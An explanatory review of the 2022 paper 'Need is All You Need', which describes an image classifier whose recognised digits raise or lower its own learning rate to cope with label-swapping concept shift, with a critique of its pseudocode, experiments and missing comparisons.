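# "Need is All You Need": Man, Damasio and Neven on homeostatic neural networks and concept shift

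## Homeostasis, feeling and the problem of changing labels

*Need is All You Need* (2022) is a machine-learning paper by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio of the University of Southern California and Hartmut Neven of Google. It presents an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Unusually, the pictures it sorts can speed up or slow down its learning. The authors call such a classifier needful and vulnerable. They report that it does slightly worse than an ordinary classifier while the correct answers stay fixed, and far better when the answers change very fast. They posted the paper on 17 May 2022 and revised it on 21 December 2024. Google employed Neven and helped to fund Man and Damasio. The idea comes from Damasio's neuroscience. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and the authors think a machine with some counterpart of that need would adapt better than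 one without it.

### How a classifier learns

The classifier is a neural network. An image enters it as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through further layers of the same kind, and ends with one score for each category. The highest score is its answer. At the start the weights are random, so the answers are guesses. Training consists of feeding in images together with their correct labels, measuring the error, and working out for every weight which direction of change would reduce that error. Each weight then moves a little way in that direction:

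new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The factor η (eta) is the learning rate, the number that sets how far a network's weights move at each training step.

An example with a single weight shows why the choice of η matters. Suppose the weight has to match a target value, and the error is half the squared distance between them. Each step closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, so after n steps a fraction (1 − η)ⁿ of the original gap is left. After fifty steps, that is about 60 per cent with η = 0.01 and about half of one per cent with η = 0.1. The slower learner still gets to a fixed target eventually, and the delay hardly matters. But if the target jumps every fifty steps, the slower learner closes only about 40 per cent of the gap before each jump and never reaches the target.

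Real examples are noisy, and a high rate makes a weight move further in response to the noise. If each example in the toy case gives the target plus random noise of variance σ², the weight eventually fluctuates around the target with variance ησ²/(2 − η), which is roughly ten times as large at η = 0.1 as at η = 0.01. Above η = 2, every step overshoots the target by more than the gap it was meant to close, and the weight diverges. No formula this simple gives the best rate for a whole network, but the same trade-off between speed and noise applies. A designer who expects stable data will pick a low rate, or lower the rate during training, and the network will then adapt more slowly if the data change.

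### Concept shift

Data can change in more than one way, and the paper is about a particular one. Write P(x) for how often each sort of image x turns up, and P(y|x) for the probability that y is the right label given the image x. *Need is All You Need* defines concept shift as a change in P(y|x) between training and testing while P(x) stays the same:

P_train(y|x) ≠ P_test(y|x), while P_train(x) = P_test(x)

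Man, Damasio and Neven illustrate concept shift with travel advertising at the start of a pandemic. A model has learned which people respond to offers of flights and hotels, but the same people now respond differently to the same offers, so its predictions no longer hold. (People's browsing presumably changed as well, and with it P(x).) The experiments use a cleaner unit of concept shift, the swap, in which two randomly chosen classes exchange labels throughout the data. After a swap of 3 and 8 among handwritten digits, every picture of a 3 is labelled 8 and every picture of an 8 is labelled 3. With ten classes of equal size, one swap would reduce a perfect classifier's accuracy to 80 per cent.

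It also couldn't tell from the pictures that the labels had changed. If people's handwriting had changed instead, P(x) would be different, and a program that compared new images with old ones could detect the change. Under concept shift the images stay the same, and the only evidence of the change is that answers that used to be right are now wrong. To cope with concept shift, a learner therefore needs some information about how its answers turn out, and it must be able to change quickly when they turn out badly.

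A network trained on one task and then on another tends to overwrite the weights that served the first. Most researchers in lifelong learning treat this forgetting as a fault and look for ways to protect what the network has already learned. Man and colleagues contrast their own problem with this one. After a swap, the old association between picture and label is false, and a network that keeps it will give wrong answers, so some forgetting is necessary.

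When labels are swapped, a network needs to discard only some of what it has learned. The strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 stay the same, and a network that lost its ability to tell the two shapes apart would have to relearn it. Only the link between each shape and its name has to change. Raising the learning rate is a rather blunt way to do this, because it enlarges the updates to every weight, including those that detect useful shapes.

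### Damasio's account of feeling

An engineer could tackle the problem of changing labels, as described so far, by looking for a better way to set η, without drawing on biology. The main question about the paper is whether it does more than that. Man, Damasio and Neven think it does, and they base this view on an account of homeostasis and feeling that Damasio has developed since the early 1990s.

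Homeostasis is the process by which every living thing keeps its internal states within the range compatible with life. Bacteria and plants have no nervous system, but they detect chemical and mechanical stimuli and respond in ways that keep them alive. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, call this sensing, and hold that bacteria and plants do it without knowing that they are doing anything. Feeling, on their account, requires a nervous system that can represent the state of the body. Damasio describes feelings as the mental expression of the state of life in the body. Through homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, an organism experiences its life as going well or badly and is prompted to respond.

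Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, describe the nerves that monitor the body's interior as unusually exposed. Most of their fibres have little or no myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates other nerves, so chemicals in the surrounding tissue can alter their signals directly. Some of the brain regions connected to them also lack the barrier that elsewhere keeps substances in the blood out of brain tissue, which allows the brain to detect hormones and toxins quickly. One such region, the area postrema, detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting before the body absorbs more of them. The exposure that helps this tissue monitor the body also leaves it open to harm from what it monitors. Man and colleagues try to give their classifier, an artificial network, a crude equivalent of this vulnerability.

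Not everyone accepts the role that Damasio gives to feeling. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a 2026 review of the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's book of that name, compares LeDoux with Damasio. LeDoux describes much the same interactions between the viscera and the nervous system, but without invoking feelings. The psychologist Arthur Reber disagrees with Damasio from the other side, holding that even single cells can be conscious, which Damasio and Damasio deny. These disputes matter less for the classifier. The paper relies on the functional claim that a regulated and vulnerable system adapts better, which could be true or false whether or not Damasio is right about consciousness.

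### Machines with a stake in their own survival

Man and Damasio made the move from organisms to machines in 2019, briefly in a symposium paper that March, *Homeostatically Motivated Intelligence for Feeling Machines*, and then in a journal essay, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. The essay begins from a complaint. Engineers tend to think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and this leaves open whose goals they are. A chess program's wins matter to its owners and not at all to the program. Leaving aside the worry that a machine bent on its own survival might be dangerous to people, the argument runs roughly as follows:

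1. Organisms survive in a changing and unpredictable world by means of homeostasis, which gives them an overarching goal of their own, namely to stay alive.
2. In organisms with minds, feelings express how that is going and help to steer behaviour.
3. A machine that ran a process resembling homeostasis might, under certain conditions, acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its own behaviour that are akin to feeling.
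4. Such a machine would work better across a range of environments.

Man and Damasio proposed building the body of such a machine from the stretchable materials used in soft robotics, some of which can sense or repair damage. They predicted that these machines would have equivalents of feeling, function better across environments, and give researchers a platform for studying consciousness, intelligence and feeling itself.

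The weak point is the step to 4. Even if self-regulation helps organisms survive, it does not follow that a machine would be better at sorting pictures, or at any other task people set it, if it had its own survival to look after. Looking after itself might just as well distract it. The step works only if the machine's survival depends on doing the task well. *Need is All You Need* creates this dependence, because its network has to recognise an object correctly to decide whether letting the object affect it would do good or harm. Accuracy then serves the network's own regulation as well as the user.

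The classifier is much simpler than the machines described in the 2019 essay. It has no body, and it bears only on the prediction about working across environments, with changing labels standing in for a changing world. It builds directly on *Truth or Consequences*, a two-page sketch in the proceedings of the 2020 Artificial Life conference. An ordinary classifier's answer, true or false, affects the network only through any correction made in training. In *Need is All You Need*, the answer also affects the network's capacity to learn.

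Machines that regulate themselves are not new, so "Need is All You Need" has to explain what is different about its own. An early example is the homeostat, an electromagnetic device of four connected units that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. Principia Cybernetica Web's *HOMEOSTAT* explains that when an experimenter pushed a critical variable away from its desired value, the machine changed its own structure in steps until it found an arrangement that kept the variable within limits. The existing arrangement could absorb small disturbances without such a change. When a larger disturbance forced the machine to reorganise itself, it could be said to have learned, as Di Paolo (2006) remarks in a set of lecture slides.

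In 2000, Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Ashby's scheme to a simulated robot that steered towards light. He then swapped the robot's left and right visual fields, so that the same pattern of light required the opposite turn, a change close to a concept shift. The variables to be kept in bounds were the activity levels of individual artificial neurons, and when a neuron's activity left its bounds, its connections could change. Robots built this way could recover their ability to find the light.

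Man and colleagues object that nothing a system of this sort does can damage its own working. The designer picks a value and a range, and the system acts to keep the value in the range. In Di Paolo's robot, a neuron that goes outside its bounds sets off a process of change, but it can still function just as well. Similarly, a cold room does a thermostat no harm. Damasio still says something similar about present-day machines. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he allows that someone can take an axe to a robot, but says that a computer is not at risk of dying so long as it has electricity. *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes a line from Damasio's latest book saying that artificial minds "have nothing to lose".

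The objection is fair but weaker than Man, Damasio and Neven suppose, because they too decide in advance what their system needs when they choose which digits raise the learning rate and which lower it. The abstract of *Need is All You Need* on the NeurIPS website is more guarded than the 2022 version, and claims only that the network has "some homeostatic features". They can reply that the learning rate, unlike the temperature of a room, is part of how the network learns. At a rate of zero the weights stop changing, and the network keeps whatever it last learned, right or wrong. At a very high rate each new batch of examples wipes out the effect of the one before. A network that lets the wrong objects affect its learning rate can end up in either state, and will then be worse at recognising the next object.

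## How the network regulates its own learning rate

The classifier in *Need is All You Need*, called a homeostatic learner, sorts images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The digits 0 to 4 have an "inhibitory" effect, which lowers the learning rate, and 5 to 9 have an "excitatory" effect, which raises it. The split between 4 and 5 is arbitrary. After classifying a digit, the learner either ingests it, which changes the rate, or rejects it, which leaves the rate unchanged.

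Man and colleagues compare this to a learner that has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer and also needs a drink every so often to regulate its arousal. If it can't tell the two drinks apart, it can't reliably wake itself up or calm itself down.

### Algorithm 1

The authors give the procedure as pseudocode, an outline of a program in a mixture of code and English, under the name Algorithm 1. Ordinary training carries on throughout, one labelled image after another. Every f steps (f = 100 is their example) the program also reconsiders the learning rate:

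1. The network classifies the current image.
2. The predicted label fixes the direction of a proposed change. A prediction of 5 or more proposes a higher rate, and a prediction of 4 or less proposes a lower one.
3. A simulated self, a trial version of the network, trains on the last f labelled examples at the proposed rate. The program then measures its accuracy on those examples.
4. Another simulated self does the same at the present rate.
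5. If the proposed rate gave strictly higher accuracy, the network adopts it. Otherwise the present rate stands.

In symbols, let η be the present rate, δ the size of the change, ŷ the predicted label, and A(η) the accuracy of a simulated self trained at rate η. Then

η′ = η + δ if ŷ ≥ 5, and η′ = η − δ if ŷ ≤ 4

new η = η′ if A(η′) > A(η), and η otherwise

The starting rate is 0.005 and the change is a tenth of that, 0.0005.

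Man, Damasio and Neven write that the learner has to answer a question like "How does this object make me feel?" Algorithm 1 instead computes how taking or leaving the object would affect the network's own functioning. It tries both and gets an accuracy score for each, and these two scores are the closest thing to a feeling in the algorithm.

These scores require much extra training and are rather coarse. If each simulated self makes one pass through the stored examples, the two train on 2f images for every f images of ordinary training, so the network does three times the training work of the constant-rate learner. With f = 100, accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point, and one extra right answer is enough to change the rate. Two networks with the same starting weights, trained on the same hundred images at rates 10 per cent apart, will often give identical answers. A tie counts as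 a rejection because the test is strict, so the rate should stay the same at many of these decisions.

### A worked example

The rates below are the paper's, and the accuracies are invented. In each row the present rate is 0.005.

| Labels in force | Image | Network's reading | Proposed rate | Right out of 100 at proposed rate | Right out of 100 at 0.005 | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
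| Original | A 7 | "seven" | 0.0055 | 91 | 89 | 0.0055 |
| "Zero" and "nine" swapped | An oval | "zero" (out of date) | 0.0045 | 78 | 80 | 0.005 |
| "Zero" and "nine" swapped | An oval | "nine" (up to date) | 0.0055 | 82 | 80 | 0.0055 |

In the first row, the network ingests the 7 because the simulated self with the higher learning rate got two more examples right. If both had scored 90, the network would have rejected the 7.

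The swap then gives every oval the label "nine" and every loop with a tail the label "zero". As *Need is All You Need* points out, this also inverts the effects of the two digits, so ovals should now raise the rate. A network that has not yet learned the new labels still classifies the oval as "zero" and proposes a lower rate. The slower simulated self learns fewer of the new labels, so the proposal fails and the rate stays at 0.005. The last row changes only how the oval is classified. A network that had already learned the new label would have proposed a higher rate and adopted it. Because of the misclassification, the first network misses one chance to speed up, and the next comes 100 steps later.

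A swap reverses an object's effect only if it exchanges a class that lowers the learning rate with one that raises it. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten classes, 25 (5 × 5) do this. The other 20 (ten pairs among the digits 0 to 4 and ten among 5 to 9) leave the effects unchanged, so four ninths of random swaps make classification harder without making the digits' effects harder to predict. After a swap of 3 and 4, for example, a network that confuses the two labels will give wrong answers but still propose a change in the right direction.

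This suggests an experiment comparing the 25 swaps that reverse effects with the 20 that don't. If misjudging an object's effect matters to the learner, it should cope worse with the first kind. Man and colleagues choose the two classes to swap at random and group their results by the number of swaps per epoch, which mixes the two kinds together.

### The loop, and whether a misread digit can do harm

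Man, Damasio and Neven call this design a "strange loop", a phrase they take from Douglas Hofstadter. Accurate classification leads to good choices about what to ingest, which improve the learning rate and make classification more accurate still. The loop can also make performance worse, which is what they mean by the learner's vulnerability. According to *Need is All You Need*, misidentifying an object can lead to "mis-prediction of the object's effects on the learner". In the analogy, a learner that mistakes beer for coffee drinks it to wake up, gets drowsy, and is then worse at telling the next two cups apart.

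In Algorithm 1, however, the true label of the current image never sets the effect. The predicted label ŷ fixes the direction of the change, the program tests a change in that direction on the simulated selves, and the network adopts either that change or none. The true label can matter only if the image is among the hundred examples used to score the simulated selves. A learner that mistook beer for coffee would therefore get the effect of coffee. Misreading a digit changes only which direction the program tries, and the program still checks that direction before adopting it.

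A small change would make the pseudocode match the text. The program would run the trial using the predicted label's effect and then, if the learner ingested the object, apply the true label's effect. Suppose the trial in the second row of the table had favoured the lower rate. The learner would have ingested the oval expecting a rate of 0.0045, but its misperception would have harmed it by leaving it at 0.0055, because the oval was now a "nine".

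Man, Damasio and Neven's wording supports both readings. Their account of the zero and nine swap goes from image to label to effect, which implies that the true label decides what an object does. But the longer abstract of *Need is All You Need* says the learning rate changes "as a direct result of perceiving and classifying the digits", which fits Algorithm 1 better. The program could settle the question. They say the MATLAB source code is in an appendix, but the 2022 text ends with its reference list and includes no appendix or code. The objection therefore applies to the published pseudocode, and the program that produced the results may have worked differently.

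If the mechanism did work as published, the learning rate would affect how well the network recognises digits, but recognising the current digit would have very little effect on the learning rate, so half of the feedback loop would be largely missing. The ten digits are about equally common, so a network that reads every image correctly will propose an increase about half the time and a decrease about half the time. So will a network that has not yet adapted to the swap of "zero" and "nine", because it wrongly proposes decreases for ovals about as often as it wrongly proposes increases for loops with tails. In both cases, choosing the direction at random would give much the same sequence of proposals.

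Bad classification does obstruct regulation in one case. If a network has deteriorated so far that it answers "one" to every image, it can only propose lowering its learning rate, even when it needs to raise it. This obstructs regulation only by keeping a useful change from being tried.

The network is still somewhat vulnerable, because it keeps the rate it adopts, and a bad one will impair its learning from then on. But the damage would come from a misleading trial, in which the hundred stored examples favoured a rate that did not suit what came next, so a network that read every digit correctly would face the same risk.

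### Need, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

The coffee drinker in the analogy needs a drink every so often. Algorithm 1 has no equivalent need, because the learning rate does not fall by itself. An animal that refused to eat would die, but a learner that rejected every digit would keep its learning rate of 0.005 indefinitely and classify exactly as the constant-rate control does, since both start at the same rate.

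A US patent application, *DESIGN OF MACHINES WITH FEELING ANALOGUES* (2021), describes a related design that comes closer to having a need. Its network models an organism with an energy level and a nervous system. The network searches handwritten digits for zeros and ones, simulates accepting or rejecting each one, and acts on the result. Accepting either digit raises the energy level. A zero also inhibits the nervous system and a one excites it, which the program can represent by changing the slope of the activation function, the rule that turns an artificial neuron's summed input into its output. Because the energy gain is separate from the effect on the nervous system, the modelled organism could have a reason to accept a digit even when that effect was unwelcome. Refusing digits would be dangerous only if energy also drained away over time, which the application does not describe.

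Man, Damasio and Neven also rely on the idea of staying alive to distinguish their method from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. They acknowledge that ingesting or rejecting a digit looks like an action, and that the accuracy that follows looks like a reward. But they argue that their learner's objective is to "keep playing the game", not to maximise an arbitrary reward through massed trial and error. The learner regulates an internal parameter that controls its ability to make good decisions, and those decisions affect the parameter in turn.

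The parameter does set the method apart, since points in a video game do not usually change how fast the player learns. The claim about staying in the game is harder to find in the pseudocode, which has no losing state. The network makes another decision 100 steps later, however badly the rate has gone wrong. Accuracy on recent examples determines each decision, and the designers chose that measure much as the designer of a reinforcement learner chooses a reward. "Need is All You Need" praises 2014 work by Keramati and Gutkin that brings homeostasis into reinforcement learning, so Man, Damasio and Neven evidently don't think the two are incompatible.

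A simpler reason for saying that Algorithm 1 is not reinforcement learning is that it doesn't use past rewards to get better at choosing, as a reinforcement learner does. It keeps no record of which proposals succeeded, and it makes every decision by the same rule. It proposes a small change, tests it, and keeps it if the score improves. This method, called hill climbing, is one of the simplest ways to search for a good setting.

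### Which learning rates the trial favours

The program scores each simulated self on the same examples it has just used for training, which makes the score a flawed guide for the search. A student can do well on a test that repeats the practice questions by memorising the answers, and a high learning rate helps a network do something similar.

The single-weight example used earlier to explain the learning rate shows the size of the problem. Let e be the gap between the weight and its true target, and let each training example equal the target plus random noise of variance σ². After one step at rate η, the squared distance between the weight and that same example is

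(1 − η)² × the old squared distance

This keeps falling until η reaches 1, where the weight lands exactly on the example, noise included. The expected squared distance from the true target is a different quantity:

(1 − η)²e² + η²σ²

It is smallest at η = e²/(e² + σ²). If the gap is three times the typical size of the noise, the best rate is 0.9, and scoring on the training example does little harm because it gives a rate of 1. If the gap is a third of the typical size of the noise, the best rate is 0.1, but scoring on the training example still gives 1.

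If the same holds for the full network, the trial will tend to favour rates that are too high. The bias will matter least when labels are changing fast and most when they are stable. "Need is All You Need" reports that the learner raised its rate readily but lowered it again far less readily, which would fit such a bias. Two things should limit it. Past a certain point, a higher rate makes the network unstable, so its score falls even on the training examples. The program also counts right answers instead of measuring distances, so a network that already gets nearly all of the hundred examples right has little to gain from fitting them more closely, and the rate stays the same when scores tie. Only an experiment can show how far the bias goes in practice. An easy one would be to train the simulated selves on the older half of the stored examples and score them on the newer half.

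Timing is another difficulty. In the most extreme condition tested, 500 swaps per epoch, a swap occurs every 100 images, and with f = 100 the program also makes a decision every 100 images. If a swap falls in the middle of the stored examples, and the store keeps each label as it was when the image was presented, the two halves contradict each other about two of the ten classes, roughly a fifth of the images. If the swap falls right after a decision, the stored examples are consistent but already out of date. The trial may still be informative, because the frequency of swaps can stay the same even though the labels change, so a learning rate that let a simulated self catch up with the last swap is a reasonable choice for the next one.

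## What the experiments found and what could explain them

Man, Damasio and Neven tested their learner on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes. The Fashion-MNIST images show clothing such as shirts and ankle boots. The network has two hidden layers, the layers between the input and the final scores, with 80 units in the first and 60 in the second. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and has a constant term, the network has 68,270 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

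The experiments compared the homeostatic learner with two others. The constant-rate learner kept its learning rate at 0.005. The random-rate learner's rate varied randomly, which tested whether any change in the rate would help. Man and colleagues ran each condition 20 times, at levels of concept shift ranging from 0 to 500 swaps per epoch.

At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 images, the network receives about ten images of each class between swaps. Each swap involves only two of the ten classes, so a class keeps its label for five swaps on average, or about 50 images of that class. At 10 swaps per epoch, a class keeps its label for about 2,500 of its images on average.

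Old knowledge goes out of date quickly at the top speed. Suppose a classifier knew perfectly which labels were in force k swaps ago and had learned nothing since. Its expected accuracy now would be

10 + 90 × (7/9)ᵏ per cent

On average, 80 per cent of the old labels are still correct after one swap, 36 per cent after five and 17 per cent after ten. A learner can do well only if the labels it has learned are no more than a few swaps out of date.

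### Results with steady rates of change

With stable labels, the constant-rate learner was the most accurate and the homeostatic learner was marginally behind. The homeostatic learner stayed close up to about 10 label swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps per epoch, the constant-rate learner fell to near chance (10 per cent with ten classes), while the homeostatic learner kept improving with training. According to *Need is All You Need*, the homeostatic learner's advantage was greatest at the highest rates of shift.

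With twenty runs per condition, lucky starting weights are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. By the formula above, the constant-rate learner's near-chance accuracy is what one would expect from knowledge ten or more swaps old. At a rate of 0.005, its weights depend on a long stretch of past images, and at 500 swaps per epoch most of those images had labels that no longer apply.

### Calm and stormy seasons

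In these experiments the frequency of swaps stayed constant throughout each run. Man, Damasio and Neven also tested seasonality, in which periods of slow and fast concept shift alternate. The learning rate rose during the fast periods, as it should, but hardly fell during the slow ones. The learner therefore entered later slow periods with a learning rate that was too high, and its accuracy suffered.

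This result weakens the claim that the learner tunes itself to its environment. A regulator has to work in both directions, as the body does when it sweats in the heat and shivers in the cold. In the main experiment, a learner whose learning rate could only rise would look much the same as a true regulator, because every run starts at the low rate of 0.005 and never needs a lower one. Only the seasonality test required the rate to come down after rising.

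The rule for accepting a change may explain much of this, because the rate stays the same when the simulated selves tie. In a calm period, both will often get nearly all of the recent examples right. A lower rate would reduce the random fluctuation of the weights, but a test on a hundred easy examples will seldom detect the improvement. Scoring the simulated selves on the examples they have just trained on would also favour the higher rate.

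Two experiments would help settle the matter. One is to start the learner at a high rate, say 0.05, with stable labels, and see whether the rate comes down. The other is to let the rate decay slightly at every step, so that the learner has to keep ingesting digits that raise the rate to hold it up. That would give the learner something much closer to a need than the published algorithm does, and might also fix the seasonal problem.

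The abstract of the 2022 version of *Need is All You Need* describes homeostatic learners as superior in environments where the rate of shift changes. The later abstract, on the NeurIPS website, calls them "resilient" instead, which suits the result better. A learner that handles rapid shift but does worse when there is little or no shift may still perform better overall than one that fails whenever shift is rapid, but it has not adjusted to each rate of shift.

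### Whether a higher learning rate explains the gain

In the published algorithm, the program uses the simulated selves to choose a learning rate and then discards them. The homeostatic learner's accuracy therefore depends on its starting weights, the labelled images it trains on, and the sequence of learning rates it uses. A second network given the same weights, images and sequence of rates would perform identically without simulating or ingesting anything. Any benefit of vulnerability must come through the learning rate, so the important question is whether a simpler method could have found rates that work as well.

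The learner's rate could increase a lot. The network makes one decision per 100 images, or 500 per epoch, and in about half of them it will propose an increase of 0.0005. If it adopted all of those increases and none of the decreases, its rate would rise from 0.005 to about 0.13 in a single epoch, 26 times the constant-rate learner's. The actual rise depends on how many proposals succeed, but the two learners can end up with very different rates early in training.

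The single-weight example used earlier shows how much this could matter. Let the target now jump at random times and in random directions, and let q be its average squared movement per step. As before, each example equals the target plus noise of variance σ². For small learning rates, the expected squared distance between the weight and the target settles near

q/(2η) + ησ²/2

The first term is the error from lagging behind the target, which shrinks as the rate rises, and the second is the error from responding to noise, which grows. Their sum is smallest at η = √q/σ, so if the jumps become a hundred times as frequent, the best rate becomes ten times as high. With σ = 1, the errors are as follows.

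| How often the target jumps | Squared error at η = 0.01 | Squared error at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely (q = 0.0001) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A hundred times as often (q = 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The low rate is better when the target is nearly still, and the high rate when it jumps often. Neither learner regulates anything, but they show the same pattern as the main experiment, except that the homeostatic learner loses very little when labels are stable. That difference is not surprising, because slight fluctuation in the weights changes the network's answer only for borderline images, whereas adapting slowly after two labels are swapped can make it wrong about nearly every image in those classes.

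*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this trade-off for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training rule given earlier. Its upper bound on the squared distance from a moving optimum includes a term for the optimum's drift, which shrinks as the step size grows, and a term for noise, which grows with the step size. The bound assumes that the error has a single, well-behaved minimum, which is not true of a network with hidden layers. It supports the general point that a learner facing fast change should usually take larger steps, but it can't give the best learning rate for Man and colleagues' network.

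The random-rate learner does little to rule out this explanation. If its rate changes as often as the homeostatic learner's and by the same amount, the rate will typically end an epoch only about 0.011 from where it started, because most of the increases and decreases cancel. Ten more decreases than increases would bring the rate to zero, where learning stops. The results for this learner can show that random changes to the rate are not enough, but they provide little evidence about how a network would do at a steadily high rate.

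### The missing comparisons

The simplest and most useful control missing from *Need is All You Need* is a constant-rate learner with a rate chosen to suit fast shift. An experimenter could try a range of constant rates at each level of shift, choose the best in one set of runs, and test it in another. If a constant rate of, say, 0.05 did as well as the homeostatic learner at 500 swaps per epoch, the main result would show only that 0.005 was too low. The homeostatic learner could still be useful for finding a good rate without being told how often the labels would change. If the homeostatic learner beat every constant rate, the changes in its rate during a run would be contributing to its performance.

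The simulated selves roughly triple the training work, so it would be reasonable to give the constant-rate control the same amount of computation, which it could use to train on each image three times. At small rates, three steps at 0.005 move the weights about as far as one step at 0.015, so even this repetition would probably help the control under fast shift.

A different control would test the role of vulnerability most directly. It would keep the simulated selves but remove the digits' effects. The program would choose at random whether to try a higher or a lower rate, then run the same trial and adopt the change under the same rule. If the network did just as well, the gain would come from searching for a better rate, and the digits' effects on the network would contribute nothing. If it did worse, that would be evidence that recognising objects correctly helps the network to regulate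 itself. Based on the published pseudocode, equal performance is more likely, because the digits already lead to trials of higher and lower rates about equally often.

Man and colleagues also make no comparison with Adam, the usual method for training large networks, or with other adaptive optimizers. Adam moves each weight using an average of its recent slopes, and scales the step according to how large those slopes have been. There is good reason to think it would have done poorly here, because after a swap the average still contains slopes that point towards the old labels. Sahu and colleagues compared Adam with plain SGD on least squares and on three harder problems, including training a small neural network. SGD did better when drift dominated, and Adam did better when noise dominated. Their theory supports the same pattern, although it compares upper bounds on the two methods' errors,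 which need not match the actual errors.

*On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) reports a similar weakness in momentum, which carries part of each past step over into the next. More momentum reliably worsened tracking in drifting regression problems and in a small neural network, while plain SGD performed comparatively well.

Given these findings, the lack of a comparison with Adam is less serious than the lack of one with a well-chosen constant learning rate. Testing Adam would still be useful, because 500 swaps per epoch is an extreme condition and Adam might well do better at intermediate levels. If it matched the homeostatic learner there, an engineer would have little reason to use the simulated selves.

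### Other ways to adapt a learning rate

Researchers studied learning rates for changing data long before the homeostatic learner. In 1996, Murata, Müller and colleagues pointed out that a rate that shrinks on a fixed schedule gives the best convergence on a stable problem but cannot follow a changing one. They cited several earlier proposals for adaptive rates, including a 1992 algorithm by Richard Sutton. MATLAB, which Man and colleagues used to write their program, has a training function, traingda, that raises the rate while learning stays stable and lowers it when the error grows too much.

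Sutton's algorithm, Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), learns a separate step size for each weight. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) describes it as learning on two levels. The lower level adjusts the weights and the upper level adjusts the step sizes, both to reduce the same error. In one test, the correct values of some weights kept flipping while those of others stayed fixed. IDBD learned to lower the step sizes for the fixed weights and keep them high for the flipping ones.

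Label swaps call for much the same division. After a swap of 3 and 8, a network that had learned the old labels perfectly could adapt just by exchanging the weights that feed its "three" and "eight" outputs. In a fully connected network of the size Man, Damasio and Neven used, these are 122 of the 68,270 weights, less than 0.2%. The homeostatic learner uses one learning rate for all the weights. An easy improvement to try would be a separate rate for the last layer, which would protect the weights that recognise shapes. IDBD would need some adaptation, because Sutton designed it for a particular quadratic error.

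Hypergradient descent keeps a single rate but adjusts it by calculus instead of trial networks. *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* derives the adjustment from the effect that a slightly different rate would have had on the error after the last step. For plain gradient descent this comes to

new η = η + β × (current slope · previous slope)

where β is a small constant and the dot means multiplying the two slopes weight by weight and adding up the results. If successive slopes point in the same direction, the last step was too short and the rate goes up. If they point in opposite directions, the step overshot and the rate goes down. When each slope comes from a new example, the method also avoids scoring a rate on the data used to train with it.

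Even so, the older methods might not have won. *MetaOptimize* (2024) lists hypergradient descent among several methods that show promise on stable problems but tend to do poorly in continual learning, where the data keep changing. A direct comparison on the same swaps would be more informative than arguing from the formulas.

Hetlearn, a model of how people and animals learn in changing conditions, is more similar to the simulated selves. *Partial models for learning in nonstationary environments* (2025) explains that Hetlearn tracks the recent performance of several learners running in parallel, instead of trying to infer everything about the environment that should affect the learning rate. The model fits behavioural data from humans and macaques, and its settings can vary tenfold without harming its performance. It adjusts its learning rate by comparing learners, with no objects that can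 help or harm it, so a biologically plausible way of adjusting the learning rate need not involve vulnerability.

The tolerance for different settings is important because every method of this kind has its own settings. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) criticizes IDBD because it removes the need to choose step sizes but still requires someone to choose how fast they change. The homeostatic learner likewise requires a starting rate, a size for each change and an interval between decisions. It would be worth using if its results depended less on those choices than the constant-rate learner's depend on the learning rate. *TIDBD* (2018) reports such evidence for a version of IDBD that learns to predict future outcomes. Its adapted step sizes did better than well-chosen fixed ones, and with an ordinary starting step size its results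 were much less sensitive to its main setting than the standard method's were to the step size.

### Simple images and sudden swaps

Man, Damasio and Neven acknowledge that they used only two simple datasets. Success on these is weak evidence of success on other problems. *Revisiting Learning Rate Control* compares several families of methods for setting the learning rate and finds that they often do very well on selected deep learning tasks but are not reliable across settings.

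They also acknowledge that they reused the same images over many epochs. The network therefore had repeated chances to learn each image's shape, even if the label changed. Some of the homeostatic learner's continued improvement at 500 swaps per epoch may come from getting better at detecting familiar shapes, which would make each new set of labels easier to learn. In a real stream of data, most images would appear only once. Training on a single pass through a much larger collection would show how much the repetition helps.

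The swaps are also unusually abrupt. In the paper's example of travel advertising at the start of a pandemic, people would presumably change their habits over days or weeks, and not all at the same time. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) studied a related problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn new tasks, and concluded that it is an artifact of the sudden task changes used in most experiments on the subject. If this loss contributed to the constant-rate learner's collapse, slower changes might have spared that learner some of the damage, even at the same low learning rate.

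An experimenter could check this by taking a constant-rate network that had collapsed at 500 swaps per epoch, holding the labels fixed, and continuing to train it at a learning rate of 0.005. If it learned as fast as a new network, the swapping had not damaged its ability to learn, and the low rate probably caused the collapse. If it learned more slowly, the swapping had also damaged that ability.

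## How the paper was received and what followed

Man, Damasio and Neven posted the paper in May 2022 and left it unchanged for two and a half years. They presented it in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and revised the posted version on 21 December, a few days after the conference ended. They probably presented it at the one-day NeuroAI Workshop, since the conference website lists a poster with a nearby number, Kitchen's *A call for intrinsic learning*, under that workshop. The workshop took anonymous submissions of up to five pages and treated them as non-archival, so acceptance there would not have counted as formal publication.

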